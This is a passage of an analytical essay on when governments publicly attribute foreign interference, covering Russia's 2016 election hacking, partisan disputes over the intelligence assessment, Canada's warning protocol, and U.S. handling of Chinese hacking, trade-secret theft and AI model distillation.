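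The answer depends heavily on how much harm escalation would cause. At 1,000 units of harm, the break-even point falls to 1 percentage point, and silence is better than naming even without sanctions. At 50 units, the break-even point rises to 20 points. Officials in 2016 feared chaos at polling places, so even a small added risk could reasonably have worried them.

Officials needed to estimate, though, how much risk a public statement would add, given what Putin already knew from the Post and from Obama himself. The timing also fits poorly with a strong fear that a public accusation would provoke an attack on the vote, because making it on 7 October gave Russia the whole last month before the election to respond.

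## Whether a warning can stay out of party politics

Obama's advisers worried in 2016 that accusing Russia would look like helping Clinton. In September they asked Republican leaders in Congress to join the Democrats in a public warning, hoping that voters and state officials would take it seriously. The Republicans agreed only to a letter that didn't mention Russia. The parties have disputed the official findings ever since, and by 2026 federal prosecutors were investigating the former CIA director over one of them.

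### The talks with Congress

Caution about party politics could have slowed the case long before Congress heard of it. When Monaco learned that hackers had broken into the DNC, she called the FBI's deputy director. She told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that she had worried the FBI would hold back because the victim was a political party in an election year, and that she had asked it to treat the DNC like any other victim.

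The White House turned to congressional leaders because of its trouble with the states. On the August conference call, several state officials had objected to federal involvement, and the White House hoped that a letter from leaders of both parties would persuade them to accept help. On 8 September Monaco, Comey and Johnson briefed the Gang of Eight and the leaders of the two homeland security committees. Comey described specific Russian activity, and Johnson explained what his department could do for the states. They left out the CIA's secret about Putin. Johnson could tell that some of the leaders were hearing even the less sensitive material for the first time, so those leaders had to consider a public statement about Russia within an hour or so of learning what it had done.

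Some of them resisted, and witnesses disagree about why. Monaco recalled that McConnell said, "You security people should be careful that you're not getting used." She took him to mean that someone was inflating the intelligence or using it for partisan ends. She said this matched what Brennan had told her about briefing McConnell two days earlier. Burr, who was also in the room, remembered it differently. At a closed hearing in July 2018, he told Monaco that McConnell had asked whether a letter from congressional leaders would add to Russia's efforts to create doubts about the election.

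In Burr's version, McConnell had the same worry that McDonough and Rice gave as a reason for the administration's caution. In Monaco's version, McConnell doubted the people bringing him the intelligence, and no wording of a joint letter would have won him over. He may have said both things. Nobody made a transcript, Monaco was speaking 11 months after the meeting and Burr 22 months after it, and each had a reason to remember it in a way that suited their own side.

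Obama then tried in person, inviting the leaders of both houses to the White House in the second week of September. The meeting was officially about the budget and his trip to China, but Rice said the main purpose was to ask them for a joint public statement on Russian interference.

The leaders of both parties sent their letter on 28 September, 20 days after the briefing. Paul Ryan, Nancy Pelosi, Mitch McConnell and Harry Reid told the president of the national association of state election directors that "malefactors" were trying to disrupt the administration of elections, but did not say that another country was involved. They encouraged states to use the help on offer and opposed designating election systems as critical infrastructure, which Johnson had already shelved.

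Haines told the committee that the difficulty of getting the letter left White House staff "disappointed", and that "we tempered our response options" as a result. This is the most direct testimony that party politics changed what the government did in 2016. But Haines was talking about responses, not the public accusation, which the administration made nine days after the letter without any Republican support. It is less certain whether party politics affected the timing. The talks took up 16 of the 25 days between the September assessment and the October statement, so the search for Republican signatures may explain much of the delay. But the agencies were still arguing about the leaks in those weeks, and no witness said how long the White House would have waited for Congress.

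Haines said that officials also quickly gave up the idea of asking Congress for stronger sanctions because they did not expect Republicans to vote for them.

### How voters judge help for their own side

Officials assumed that many of Trump's supporters would dismiss an accusation that made him look like Russia's candidate. They had no polls or experiments to base this on, but the political scientists Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks later ran a relevant experiment.

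For *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention*, Tomz and Weeks surveyed 2,948 American adults online in March and April 2018. According to their summary, reproduced by Election Law Blog, every participant read about an imaginary 2024 presidential election in which China, Turkey or Pakistan took an interest. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions. In one, the foreign country stayed out of the election. The paper labels the other three an endorsement, a threat and an operation.

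Only 5% disapproved of the foreign country's conduct when it stayed out, but about 40% did when it merely said in public whom it preferred. Disapproval grew further as the interference became more serious.

Americans were also more likely to condemn the foreign country, lose faith in democracy and want retaliation when the country backed the other party than when it backed their own. Participants were randomly assigned the stories they read, so differences among them are unlikely to explain this gap.

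The officials' assumption therefore had a basis, but the experiment does not quite test it. Participants read about the interference as a fact and did not have to take the word of a president from the other party. Outside the survey, voters can deny that the interference happened as well as excuse it, so the gap between the parties may be wider than the survey found. Also, by the spring of 2018 Americans had been arguing about Russia for more than a year, so some participants may have learned how their party was supposed to react.

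The participants also rejected military responses, even when the foreign country had attacked their own party. A president who names the attacker is therefore more likely to face a divided public than an enraged one. This weakens one argument for silence, because the public pressure for war that worries leaders in Carson's theory looks small for election interference.

A government can try to avoid the division by not saying whom the attacker wants to help. The administration did this in October 2016, but it can't have helped much, because everyone knew whose emails WikiLeaks was publishing.

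Candidates may also risk little by accepting foreign help. When an ABC News interviewer asked Trump in June 2019 about taking information on an opponent from a foreign government, he replied, "It's not interference. They have information. I think I'd take it." In *What Americans really think about foreign interference in U.S. elections*, Tomz and Weeks (2019) brought their survey results into the debate that followed. *(When) Would Voters Punish Candidates for Seeking Foreign Help* describes a later study by Tomz, which focuses on candidates who invite foreign interference. Tomz ends by asking whether Americans are "uniquely tolerant because of polarization" or whether voters in other democracies would react similarly. If a party's own voters forgive a candidate for taking foreign help, its leaders in Congress have little reason to sign a warning about it.

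### Three reviews of the 2017 assessment

Kerry sent Obama a memo proposing that a national commission establish what Russia had done. It would have had members from both parties, like the Warren Commission that investigated President Kennedy's assassination. Obama instead gave the job to the intelligence agencies, which took one month to produce their assessment of January 2017. A commission would have taken much longer, but Republicans would have found it harder to dismiss its findings as the work of Obama's appointees.

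Three official reviews have examined the assessment. The Republican-led Senate Intelligence Committee published the fourth volume of its report in April 2020. It found the assessment coherent and well supported, found no sign of political pressure on the analysts, and treated the NSA's lower confidence about Putin's aims as an honest disagreement.

Republican staff of the House Intelligence Committee were much more critical of the finding that Putin preferred Trump. In a report that Gabbard declassified in July 2025, they accepted most of the agencies' judgements, including that Russia had interfered, but argued that the evidence for this preference was thin and depended heavily on an ambiguous fragment of a sentence from one source.

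The findings of the CIA's own review, which its director John Ratcliffe published the same month, fell between the two. The reviewers criticised the rushed timetable and the unusually close involvement of the agency heads. They thought moderate confidence would have suited the finding about Putin's aims better than the high confidence the CIA and FBI had given it.

| Review | Did Russia interfere? | Did Putin want to help Trump? |
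|---|---|---|
| Senate Intelligence Committee, 2020 | Yes | Yes; the agencies' different confidence levels were reasonable |
| House Republican staff, released 2025 | Yes | The evidence was too weak to say so |
| CIA, 2025 | Yes | Defensible, but not with high confidence |

The reviewers disagreed much less than the politicians did. None of them concluded that Russia had stayed out of the election. The disputed finding was about which party Russia was trying to help, and it is the hardest to prove because it depends on what Putin wanted.

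The other dispute is about the Steele dossier, a collection of reports by a former British intelligence officer on supposed ties between Trump and Russia. Democrats had paid for the dossier, and the agencies attached a summary of it to the most secret version of the assessment. According to the CIA's reviewers, senior CIA officers had warned Brennan against including it, but he wrote that the information warranted inclusion. The Senate committee found that the analysts had not used it to reach their conclusions. Even if the summary added nothing to the analysis, including it gave critics a fair reason to question the whole assessment.

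### Prosecutors and the assessment

Gabbard accused Obama and his aides of conspiring against Trump and sent her material to the Justice Department. Obama called the claims "ridiculous and a weak attempt at distraction", according to The Daily Beast's *Trump’s MAGA Revenge Goon Squad Flees After Election Wipeout*. An investigation based in southern Florida began in August 2025, according to HeadTopics' *Top prosecutor Jason Reding Quiñones, tapped for Russiagate ‘conspiracy’ probe, quits DOJ*. Supporters and opponents both call it the "grand conspiracy" case because investigators are looking for a single plot against Trump across two Democratic administrations.

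A narrower line of inquiry is whether Brennan lied to the House Judiciary Committee in 2023 about the dossier and the assessment. Jim Jordan, the committee's Republican chairman, asked the Justice Department in October 2025 to prosecute him. Brennan denies lying, and his lawyer told a judge that the investigation had no "legally justifiable basis". Newsmax's *Sources* (2026) notes that the Justice Department, a bipartisan Senate committee and the CIA review had all affirmed the core conclusions that the investigators were revisiting.

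In January 2026 senior officials pressed for charges against Brennan, but some career prosecutors in Florida resisted because they thought the evidence was relatively weak (Polantz, Rabinowitz and Perez, *Justice Department’s brewing case against former CIA chief*, 2026). The House Intelligence Committee voted on 24 March to send the Justice Department classified transcripts, according to Mint's *Former CIA Director John Brennan faces DOJ scrutiny*. In April the department removed the career prosecutor leading the case after she expressed doubts about it. *Witnesses subpoenaed to testify before D.C. grand jury in John Brennan investigation* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Joseph diGenova, who had supported Trump's legal efforts to overturn the 2020 election, then joined the case.

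DiGenova left on 10 September without charging anyone. "If you want indictments where there's no evidence, you have an ethical problem", he told the New York Post. He also said he still believed in the investigation and that such cases needed time. Some people close to the investigation accused him of "slow-rolling" indictments. Four days later, Brennan's lawyers said they expected charges in two investigations and that a grand jury had called him to testify on 15 October, as Deese (2026) reported in *John Brennan likely to face prosecution in two cases*.

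In the following weeks investigators postponed the testimony of several witnesses. On 6 November, three days after the midterm elections, the chief federal prosecutor in Miami also resigned (the Los Angeles Times' *2 Justice Department officials resign* (2026) recounts the departures). CBS News' *Top DOJ official resigns amid questions surrounding "grand conspiracy" probe* reported that day that the investigation had produced no charges establishing the alleged plot. Attorney General Todd Blanche had said in late October that the investigation would continue "as it should". Litman, in *The Grand Conspiracy's Grand Collapse*, called it a "grab bag" of Trump's grievances about 2016.

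Comey does face charges over conduct in the same period, though they do not concern the assessment. Prosecutors accuse him of having someone give national defence information to a reporter in October 2016. Comey says he is innocent, and his lawyer says the first Trump administration investigated the matter and decided not to charge anyone, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-FBI chief and Trump critic James Comey hit with fresh charges*.

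Prosecutors have so far charged nobody over the assessment, but the people under investigation have paid legal fees and worried about their reputations for a year or more. An analyst who now has to write that a foreign state prefers one candidate knows that the next administration may demand his emails, which gives him a clear incentive to soften the finding. No official has said publicly that he did this, and it would be hard to detect. Those who want prosecutions could argue that officials who may have to answer for their work will be more careful not to slant intelligence towards their own party, and that the public would then trust warnings more. That would be a good argument if the prosecutors had found slanted intelligence.

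### Trump's speech of 16 July 2026

In 2016 Obama kept his name off the accusation against Russia because he feared looking partisan. Trump made his accusation against China himself, in a televised address on 16 July 2026, 110 days before the midterm elections. He said China had carried out what was believed to be "the largest compromise of election data in history", had acquired 220 million voter files and had wanted him to lose in 2020.

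Trump spent much of the speech on Americans. He said members of a "Deep State" had hidden the intelligence from him while he was president. NewsX's *Trump Accuses China of Stealing 220 Million Voter Files in 2020 Election* (2026) reports that he told the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to find out why, "to fire those involved", and to file criminal charges if appropriate. He also pressed Congress to pass a bill requiring voters to show identification and proof of citizenship.

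Trump announced no penalty against China, and a White House official said the next day that planning for Xi Jinping's state visit in September was going ahead, according to Liptak in *Trump alleged China took US election data*. That evening Trump suggested that the United States and China might host a World Cup together. The Chinese foreign ministry said the accusation had "no factual ground".

The evidence supports part of what Trump said. The documents he released show Chinese intelligence services gathering very large amounts of data on Americans, including voter records from many states. Some of those records were already public, and political consultants routinely buy such files. The documents contain no evidence that China used the data to change votes or could have done so. They also describe a Chinese group tracking the email accounts of Joe Biden's campaign staff, which fits poorly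 with the alleged plot to help Biden, although spies do watch candidates they favour. The claim that Beijing tried to damage Trump's chances was a minority view among the intelligence agencies.

The accusation was not especially new either. An unclassified assessment published in 2021 said China had been collecting information on American voters, parties and candidates since at least 2008, probably to predict election results. It found no sign that any foreign government had tried to alter voter registrations, ballots or counts in 2020. The agencies did that work under Ratcliffe, whom Trump had appointed. Khaleej Times' *'Shocking vulnerabilities': Trump accuses China of 2020 election interference* (2026) reports that some White House officials worried before the speech that disclosing the material could mislead people.

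Partisan pressure can produce accusations as well as silence. It kept a government quiet when an accusation would have looked like help for the president's party, but it also helped to produce a loud accusation when the president thought one would support his own account of a lost election. Such accusations may do more lasting harm to later warnings than silence does. If voters come to see an accusation against a foreign state as domestic politics, they will discount the next one even if the evidence is excellent.

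### Canada's panel

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wanted permanent arrangements for warning the public, and it wanted presidents to put politics aside when speaking about foreign threats to elections. Canada had already gone further by taking the decision whether to warn the public away from politicians.

Justin Trudeau's government in Canada adopted the Critical Election Incident Public Protocol in 2019. During a campaign, five senior civil servants decide whether to warn the public: the head of the civil service, the prime minister's national security adviser, and the top officials of the justice, public safety and foreign ministries. They can issue a warning only if they agree that an incident, or several incidents together, threatens the country's ability to hold a free and fair election. They tell the prime minister and the other party leaders about the warning before announcing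 it, but the politicians cannot stop it.

The panel made no announcement during the elections of 2019 and 2021, although China interfered in both. In 2021 false claims spread on Chinese-language media about Kenny Chiu, a Conservative member of parliament who had proposed a public register of foreign agents. He lost his seat. Officials saw the claims but could not be sure that Beijing was behind them, and the panel did not think they threatened the election as a whole. Marie-Josée Hogue, the judge who led a public inquiry into the two elections, found that foreign interference had not changed which party won but might have affected the result in a small number of districts.

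Giving the decision to civil servants removed the motive that worried Obama's advisers, since none of the five was running for office. But it did not lead to earlier warnings, because the threshold was very high and the officials also feared that an announcement would damage confidence in the vote. Any announcement from a panel that speaks only when a whole election is in danger will also cause alarm, which gives its members another reason to stay silent.

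Canada worked around this problem in the April 2025 election. The panel again made no announcement, but the government's task force on election threats gave regular public briefings during the campaign and described incidents well below the panel's threshold. On 7 April it reported that a popular news account on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service, was linked to the Chinese Communist Party and was running an information operation about the Liberal prime minister, Mark Carney. Some posts praised him and others attacked him. On 21 April, a week before the vote, officials described an online campaign against Joe Tay, a Conservative candidate. The Hong Kong police had offered a reward for his arrest.

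Canada's record is encouraging but limited. Officials named China twice during a campaign, in cases involving different main parties, and neither warning became the central issue of the election. Regular briefings probably helped, because nobody had to explain why officials had suddenly chosen to speak. But both operations were small, and Canada has not yet had to announce mid-campaign that a foreign state has stolen one party's emails to help the other.

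### The American notification rules

In September 2018 President Trump signed an order on sanctions for election interference. It also requires the intelligence agencies to report on foreign interference after each federal election, which led to the 2021 assessment. On 19 October 2018, 18 days before the midterms, four departments and agencies issued a joint statement about "ongoing campaigns" by Russia, China and other foreign actors, including Iran. Clark (2018) reproduces the statement in *Document*. The statement shows that American officials could warn the public shortly before an election without a political fight. That was easier because they named three countries at once, described no particular incident and didn't say which party any of the three wanted to help.

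In November 2019 the administration published a procedure for deciding when to tell victims and the public about a specific operation. It said that partisan politics should play no role. In the version used in 2024, specialists first checked whether the intelligence was credible, and senior agency officials then decided whom to notify.

Officials named attackers much faster under these rules than in 2016. On 20 October 2020 voters in several states received threatening emails claiming to be from the Proud Boys, a far-right group. Ratcliffe, then the director of national intelligence, blamed Iran the next evening. On 10 August 2024 Trump's campaign said that Iran had hacked it, and the intelligence office, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency confirmed Iran's role on 19 August. Haines, who had been one of the cautious officials in 2016, was by then the director of national intelligence.

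The government named Iran within nine days in 2024 and one day in 2020, compared with 115 days for Russia in 2016, but the rules may not be the reason. The 2024 case was politically easy, because a Democratic administration was defending a Republican candidate and nobody could accuse it of helping its own side. Microsoft had also already described Iranian hacking of a presidential campaign. The 2020 case is a better test, because the accusation could have looked self-serving. Ratcliffe said that the emails were meant to damage Trump, and some Democrats immediately objected to that claim, but they did not seriously dispute that Iran had sent them. As in the reviews of the 2017 assessment, the two parties can usually accept who did it, but they fight over whom it was supposed to help. This suggests that a government should say who did it as soon as that finding is ready, and keep it separate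 from any finding about whom the attacker wanted to help.

The second Trump administration dismantled much of the system behind these warnings in 2025. In February Pam Bondi, the attorney general, disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence, saying this would free resources for more pressing work and reduce the risk of political abuse. The federal cybersecurity agency cut back its election work. In August Gabbard announced that she would wind down her office's centre on foreign influence, which had helped to run the notification process, and move its core functions elsewhere. She argued that the previous administration had used the centre to justify suppressing free speech.

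By the summer before the 2026 midterms, the most prominent warning about a foreign state and American elections had come from President Trump, in a speech that also promoted a bill. Not all the states had been notified beforehand. Trump said that evening that his administration was "in the process of notifying states" whose data China and others had compromised (quoted in Chastain, 2026, *Trump*). Executive-branch rules could not stop a president from making the accusation himself, or stop his appointees from closing the offices meant to make it. Canada's protocol is also only a government directive, so a future cabinet could change it. A law would be harder to undo, but to pass one, Congress would need votes from a party that might expect the next warning to embarrass it.

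## Whether trade interests silence the accusation or only remove the penalty

Money is the usual explanation for why the United States said so little about Chinese theft of trade secrets in the 2000s. American companies were earning more in China every year, and their government wanted that trade to grow. Party politics explains little, because neither party gained from the theft and presidents of both parties tolerated it.

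Trade interests might stop a government from naming the thief at all, or only from punishing him. The difference matters to the next victim, who can use the name to protect himself even if nobody is punished.

Economic espionage is state-backed theft of company secrets to benefit the state's own firms. American officials have long treated it as worse than spying on governments, which the United States also does.

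### Why companies and officials kept quiet

In March 2009 the FBI told Coca-Cola that hackers were inside its network. The company was trying to buy China Huiyuan Juice for $2.4 billion, and the intruders were taking files about the deal. China's commerce ministry rejected the purchase days later. Coca-Cola did not disclose the break-in, which became public only when Bloomberg reported it in November 2012.

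Many companies had similar reasons to say nothing. A foreign firm in China needed licences, approval for mergers and, in some industries, orders from state-owned companies. A firm that accused the Chinese state of theft was accusing its regulator and perhaps its best customer. Officials could retaliate by delaying a permit or ordering a surprise inspection, and the firm would struggle to prove that this was retaliation.

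Staying silent also protected a company's share price. Investors who hear that a company has had its designs stolen may expect lower profits, and some may sue. American regulators did little to make companies disclose thefts. The Securities and Exchange Commission issued its first guidance on cyber incidents only in October 2011, and companies still had to judge which thefts were important enough to report.

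Each company could reasonably stay quiet even if all of them would have gained from speaking up. A company that complained by itself would face all of Beijing's anger, while its competitors would benefit from any improvement in Chinese behaviour and might also win its contracts.

NPR and the television programme Frontline interviewed dozens of American officials and business people for an investigation published in 2019. They heard that the theft had been an open secret for almost two decades, and that companies had too much money at stake to complain. Former officials have an interest in blaming companies, but they did need companies' help, because a prosecutor can hardly bring a trade-secrets case without a victim who will hand over evidence.

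Officials had their own hopes for the relationship. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, and supporters of its entry expected trade to make the country more open and law-abiding. They thought China would protect inventions once its own firms had some worth protecting. American goods exports to China rose from about $16 billion in 2000 to about $92 billion in 2010. The US government also wanted China's help in dealing with North Korea's nuclear programme.

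Doubt about the evidence also explains some of the silence, because identifying an attacker was still difficult in the 2000s. That decade is therefore a poor test of the effect of trade. The years after 2012 are a better test, because American analysts could by then identify Chinese hackers more reliably.

### Two companies speak first

On 12 January 2010 Google announced that hackers had attacked it from China and stolen some of its intellectual property. It said they had also targeted at least 20 other large companies and the email accounts of Chinese human rights activists. Google did not accuse the Chinese government, but it said it would stop censoring its Chinese search results, and by March it had moved the service to Hong Kong.

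Google had less to lose from this than most companies, because its Chinese rival Baidu dominated search in China and Google earned only a small part of its revenue there. Adobe acknowledged an attack on the same day, but few of the other targets came forward.

Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, asked Beijing for an explanation, but the US government made no accusation of its own. In October 2011 its counterintelligence office called "Chinese actors" the world's most active and persistent perpetrators of economic espionage. The office also admitted that intelligence agencies had been unable to attribute many of the intrusions at companies to a state sponsor.

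In February 2013, Mandiant, an American security firm, traced one group of hackers to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army and to the part of Shanghai where the unit had its headquarters. By Mandiant's count, the group had stolen data from at least 141 organisations since 2006 and typically stayed in a victim's network for about a year. Mandiant also published more than 3,000 technical indicators so that other companies could look for the same intruders.

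Mandiant's accusation had made it easier for officials to speak, because Beijing had denied it and trade had continued. In March Tom Donilon, Obama's national security adviser, complained publicly about intrusions from China "on an unprecedented scale". In May the Pentagon told Congress that some of them appeared to be the work of the Chinese government and military. In June Edward Snowden began leaking documents about the NSA's own spying, which gave Beijing an easy reply and may have delayed stronger action.

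### The charges of May 2014

On 19 May 2014 the Justice Department published charges against five officers of Unit 61398. Prosecutors said the officers had stolen from Westinghouse, Alcoa, US Steel, Allegheny Technologies, the American arm of the solar company SolarWorld, and the steelworkers' union. Westinghouse lost designs for pipes in a nuclear plant while building four reactors in China. SolarWorld lost details of its costs and prices while fighting a trade case against Chinese manufacturers.

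Four of the six victims were already in trade disputes with Chinese producers, so they had less goodwill to lose than a firm like Coca-Cola. Westinghouse is the strongest counterexample to the theory that trade keeps victims silent, because it had a lot of business in China to protect.

China denied the charges and suspended a working group on cyber security that the two governments had set up the year before. It did not start a trade war, and American goods exports to China were slightly higher in 2014 than in 2013. A contract lost to a European competitor would not show up in these totals, but China's reaction was milder than companies had feared. None of the five officers has stood trial.

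American exports to China were much larger when the government named and charged Chinese officers than when officials were keeping quiet. A large trade relationship alone therefore did not prevent the government from doing so.

### The stolen personnel files

A year later, the government was more reluctant to accuse China. In June 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps files on federal employees, disclosed that hackers had stolen its data. The data turned out to include background-check records on 21.5 million people. Clapper called China "the leading suspect" at a conference, but the Obama administration never formally accused it.

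Trade does not seem to have been the main reason for silence, since officials were more willing to accuse China of stealing secrets from companies that traded with it than of stealing personnel files. Clapper suggested a better explanation when he said that the United States would have done the same given the chance. The administration wanted Beijing to accept a rule against stealing secrets to benefit companies, and an accusation over ordinary spying would have made that rule less clear. Officials were also reluctant to reveal their evidence, according to The Washington Post that July. They had enough reason to stay silent without Xi Jinping's planned visit to Washington, though it may have made them more cautious.

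### The sanctions that Obama withheld

Obama's sanctions order of April 2015 also covered hackers who steal commercial secrets to gain a competitive advantage. By the end of that summer, newspapers were reporting that the administration would soon use it against Chinese companies.

*Obama administration will hold China sanctions after all* (Hackett, 2015) describes an all-night meeting that senior American officials held on Friday 11 September. It reportedly included Meng Jianzhu, an envoy of Xi's who ran China's domestic security commission. The administration then put sanctions on China on hold, days before Xi's first state visit. One anonymous official spoke of "substantial agreement" on cyber security. Another told Reuters that officials wanted to avoid "casting a shadow over Xi's visit".

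On 25 September Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking to give its companies a competitive advantage. China had always denied doing this, so it could make the promise without admitting to past theft. The promise did not cover ordinary spying.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House is scrambling for a way to punish Russian hackers* reports that American officials later said the threat of sanctions had led Xi to negotiate. The officials had a motive to believe their own policy worked, but the timing supports them, since Meng arrived within two weeks of the first reports about sanctions. Diplomacy removed the penalty in this case. The United States got a promise about hacking in return and did not have to take back its accusation, which had been public for more than a year.

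### Whether the theft fell

The best-known evidence is a June 2016 report by FireEye, a security firm that had bought Mandiant, on 72 hacking groups it believed were based in China. The number of networks these groups were breaking into had fallen from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016.

Most of the fall came too early for the agreement to explain it. FireEye dated the decline from mid-2014, shortly after the indictment and more than a year before Xi's promise. Naming the officers may have helped, but Xi was also reorganising the army and prosecuting corrupt officers, some of whom may have been selling stolen secrets for their own profit. FireEye thought several of these causes had worked together.

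The figures also cover only the break-ins that one company could see. Chinese hacking was moving from the army to the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence agency, whose hackers were harder to detect, so some of the apparent decline may have been better concealment. CrowdStrike reported in October 2015 that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into at least seven American technology and pharmaceutical companies, beginning the day after Obama and Xi announced their agreement.

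By November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, was saying that China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement. On 20 December the Justice Department charged two men with stealing company secrets in association with the Ministry of State Security. The relative quiet had lasted two years, perhaps a little longer, and ended around the time the two countries began a tariff war, which left Beijing with less reason to keep its promise.

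The December charges are also a useful test of the effect of trade talks, because they came 19 days after Trump and Xi agreed to a 90-day truce in the tariff war. The US government still named the ministry and got allies to join the condemnation, but it announced no sanctions.

### How people estimate the losses

At a congressional hearing on 22 April 2026, Senator Chuck Grassley put the cost of Chinese technology theft at $400 billion to $600 billion a year, according to Fox Business' *White House accuses China of 'industrial-scale' AI technology theft*. The upper end matches an influential estimate from 2017 by the Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property, a private group. The commission put the annual cost at between $225 billion and $600 billion. It got there roughly as follows:

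1. The American economy produced about $18 trillion a year.
2. Theft of trade secrets costs between 1% and 3% of that, or $180 billion to $540 billion.
3. Counterfeit goods and pirated software add somewhat less than $60 billion.

The commission took the range of 1% to 3% from a 2014 study by the accountants PwC and the Center for Responsible Enterprise and Trade. They looked at estimates for other hidden activities, such as tax evasion, corruption and drug trafficking, and assumed that trade-secret theft was of a similar size, rather than counting stolen secrets. Nearly all of the gap between the commission's low and high totals comes from choosing 1% or 3%.

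The total also includes theft by people at home and in countries other than China. Anyone who quotes $600 billion as the cost of Chinese theft is using the commission's highest figure and blaming all of it on China. The theft also need not involve much hacking, since an employee can walk out with a company's secrets.

Even with a better count, losses would be hard to estimate because a secret has no market price. Suppose a company spends $100 million developing a process and a Chinese rival steals it. The company may lose nothing if the rival never gets the process to work, but it could lose several times what it spent, over many years, if the rival undercuts it around the world. Surveys of victims don't solve this problem, because many companies don't know or won't say what they have lost, and a few enormous answers can dominate the result.

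The government's figures vary widely. In 2011 the counterintelligence office cited academic estimates of losses from economic espionage of $2 billion to $400 billion a year. In 2018 the US Trade Representative estimated that Chinese technology policies, including theft, did at least $50 billion of harm a year. The true cost of theft could be higher, since much of it goes undetected, but the range of $400 billion to $600 billion is not a measurement.

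The losses from trade-secret theft are harder to estimate than the losses from retaliation, which probably makes officials more likely to stay silent. A company can tell the White House which contract it will lose if Beijing retaliates, and when. The losses from stolen designs come later and fall partly on companies that don't know about the theft.

### The truce of October 2025

Trump and Xi reached another trade truce on 30 October 2025. The United States agreed not to impose 100% tariffs, and China held off on requiring export licenses for rare earth minerals and magnets that American manufacturers need.

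On 3 December the Financial Times reported that Washington had halted plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security to avoid derailing the trade truce. The sanctions were meant to punish Salt Typhoon, a spying campaign that had reached telephone companies in many countries and the network of a US state's Army National Guard. NDTV's *US Halted Plans To Sanction Chinese Spy Agency To Maintain Trade Truce* (2025) carries a Reuters account of the report. Reuters could not immediately verify it and the Treasury declined to comment, so the claim depends on what unnamed officials told one newspaper.

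Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* took the report as a sign of a wider retreat. It overstated the case by saying that the administration had not publicly responded to Salt Typhoon, or to any of several other Chinese attacks on government agencies over the previous year. In August 2025, agencies from the US and a dozen allies had published a technical alert on Salt Typhoon that named three Chinese companies and linked them to the army and the ministry. In March of that year, the Justice Department had charged 12 Chinese nationals with hacking, including two officers of the police ministry, and had mentioned the late-2024 break-in at the US Treasury.

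The government had therefore named the culprits before the truce, and afterwards it reportedly gave up the sanctions. Matt Pearl of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Axios that past administrations had commonly toned down both their rhetoric and actions against China during economic negotiations. He added that indictments, visa restrictions and offensive cyber operations were still available.

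Officials reportedly said that Trump's administration withheld sanctions over Salt Typhoon to protect a deal, although one could argue that Salt Typhoon deserved none anyway because it was mostly ordinary spying. A US official told Axios that the deal covered rare earths, farm purchases and the ingredients of fentanyl. In 2015, by contrast, Obama withheld sanctions over hacking in return for a promise about hacking itself.

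### When a blacklist is the accusation

Some penalties cannot be separated from the accusation. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign companies that threaten American security and bars them from receiving American goods, software and technology without a licence, which officials usually refuse. A company left off the list therefore avoids both the official accusation and the penalty.

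In June 2026 Reuters reported that a committee of several departments had approved more than 100 companies for the list the year before, but that the administration had held off publishing their names. The companies included DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and CXMT, China's main maker of memory chips. Some had supplied parts for Russian drones that came down in Poland, and dozens had sold restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities (relayed in Moise, 2026, *SUA amână sancțiunile contra DeepSeek și companiilor din domeniul AI*).

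The list had gone without additions since October 2025, its longest gap in a decade. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, said that trade policy was taking precedence over a critical security tool. Collins (2026) writes in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* that the White House wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

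This is the strongest recent evidence that trade interests keep governments from naming offenders as well as from punishing them. A senior State Department official had already said publicly that DeepSeek supported Chinese military and intelligence operations. The less famous companies are a greater worry, because an American supplier that had never heard of them could have kept selling to them for months after officials had decided that it shouldn't.

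The restraint was partial. In July, Beijing complained that Washington had blacklisted more than 60 Chinese companies despite the goodwill of a summit in May (Seth (2026), in *China accuses US of ignoring Trump, Xi rapport and targeting Chinese firms*).

### Accusations over distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, which copies part of the other model's ability. In one published example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to improve a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

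On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, issued a memo about "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models. Fox Business reports that he said the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxies, accounts or connections to disguise who was querying the models. Trump was due in Beijing three weeks later, so the approaching summit did not keep the White House quiet.

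Kratsios worded the accusation carefully, though. He blamed "foreign entities, primarily in China", which places most of the culprits there but leaves open whether the Chinese government is behind them. Google had drawn the same distinction in 2010. Kratsios also promised action.

*China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation carried by NDTV, reports that in July American officials privately raised the distillation of American models with Chinese regulators in Chengdu and warned that some of it could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against actual theft, but promised nothing definite. In September, the month of Xi's state visit, American authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. By mid-October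 Washington had not put any Chinese company on the Entity List over it, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

This looks like the Salt Typhoon case, with an accusation but no penalty. But trade is a less convincing explanation for the missing penalty here, because distillation is not illegal. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models, so a company that does this may be breaking a contract. Whether this is also theft is a harder legal question. The Chinese government's role is also unclear. Its published policies encourage distillation in general but don't tell companies to distil American models.

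One American official told Reuters that distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. If the official is right, the losses are large, though nobody has yet found a good way to measure them.

In November Washington announced further restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, ahead of a meeting between Trump and Xi planned for the 18th and 19th in Shenzhen. The restrictions could hurt Chinese AI companies far more than adding a few names to a blacklist would. They also show that the administration's restraint had limits, after the Financial Times reported in December 2025 that it would not enact major new export controls.

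### The accusation of 26 August 2026

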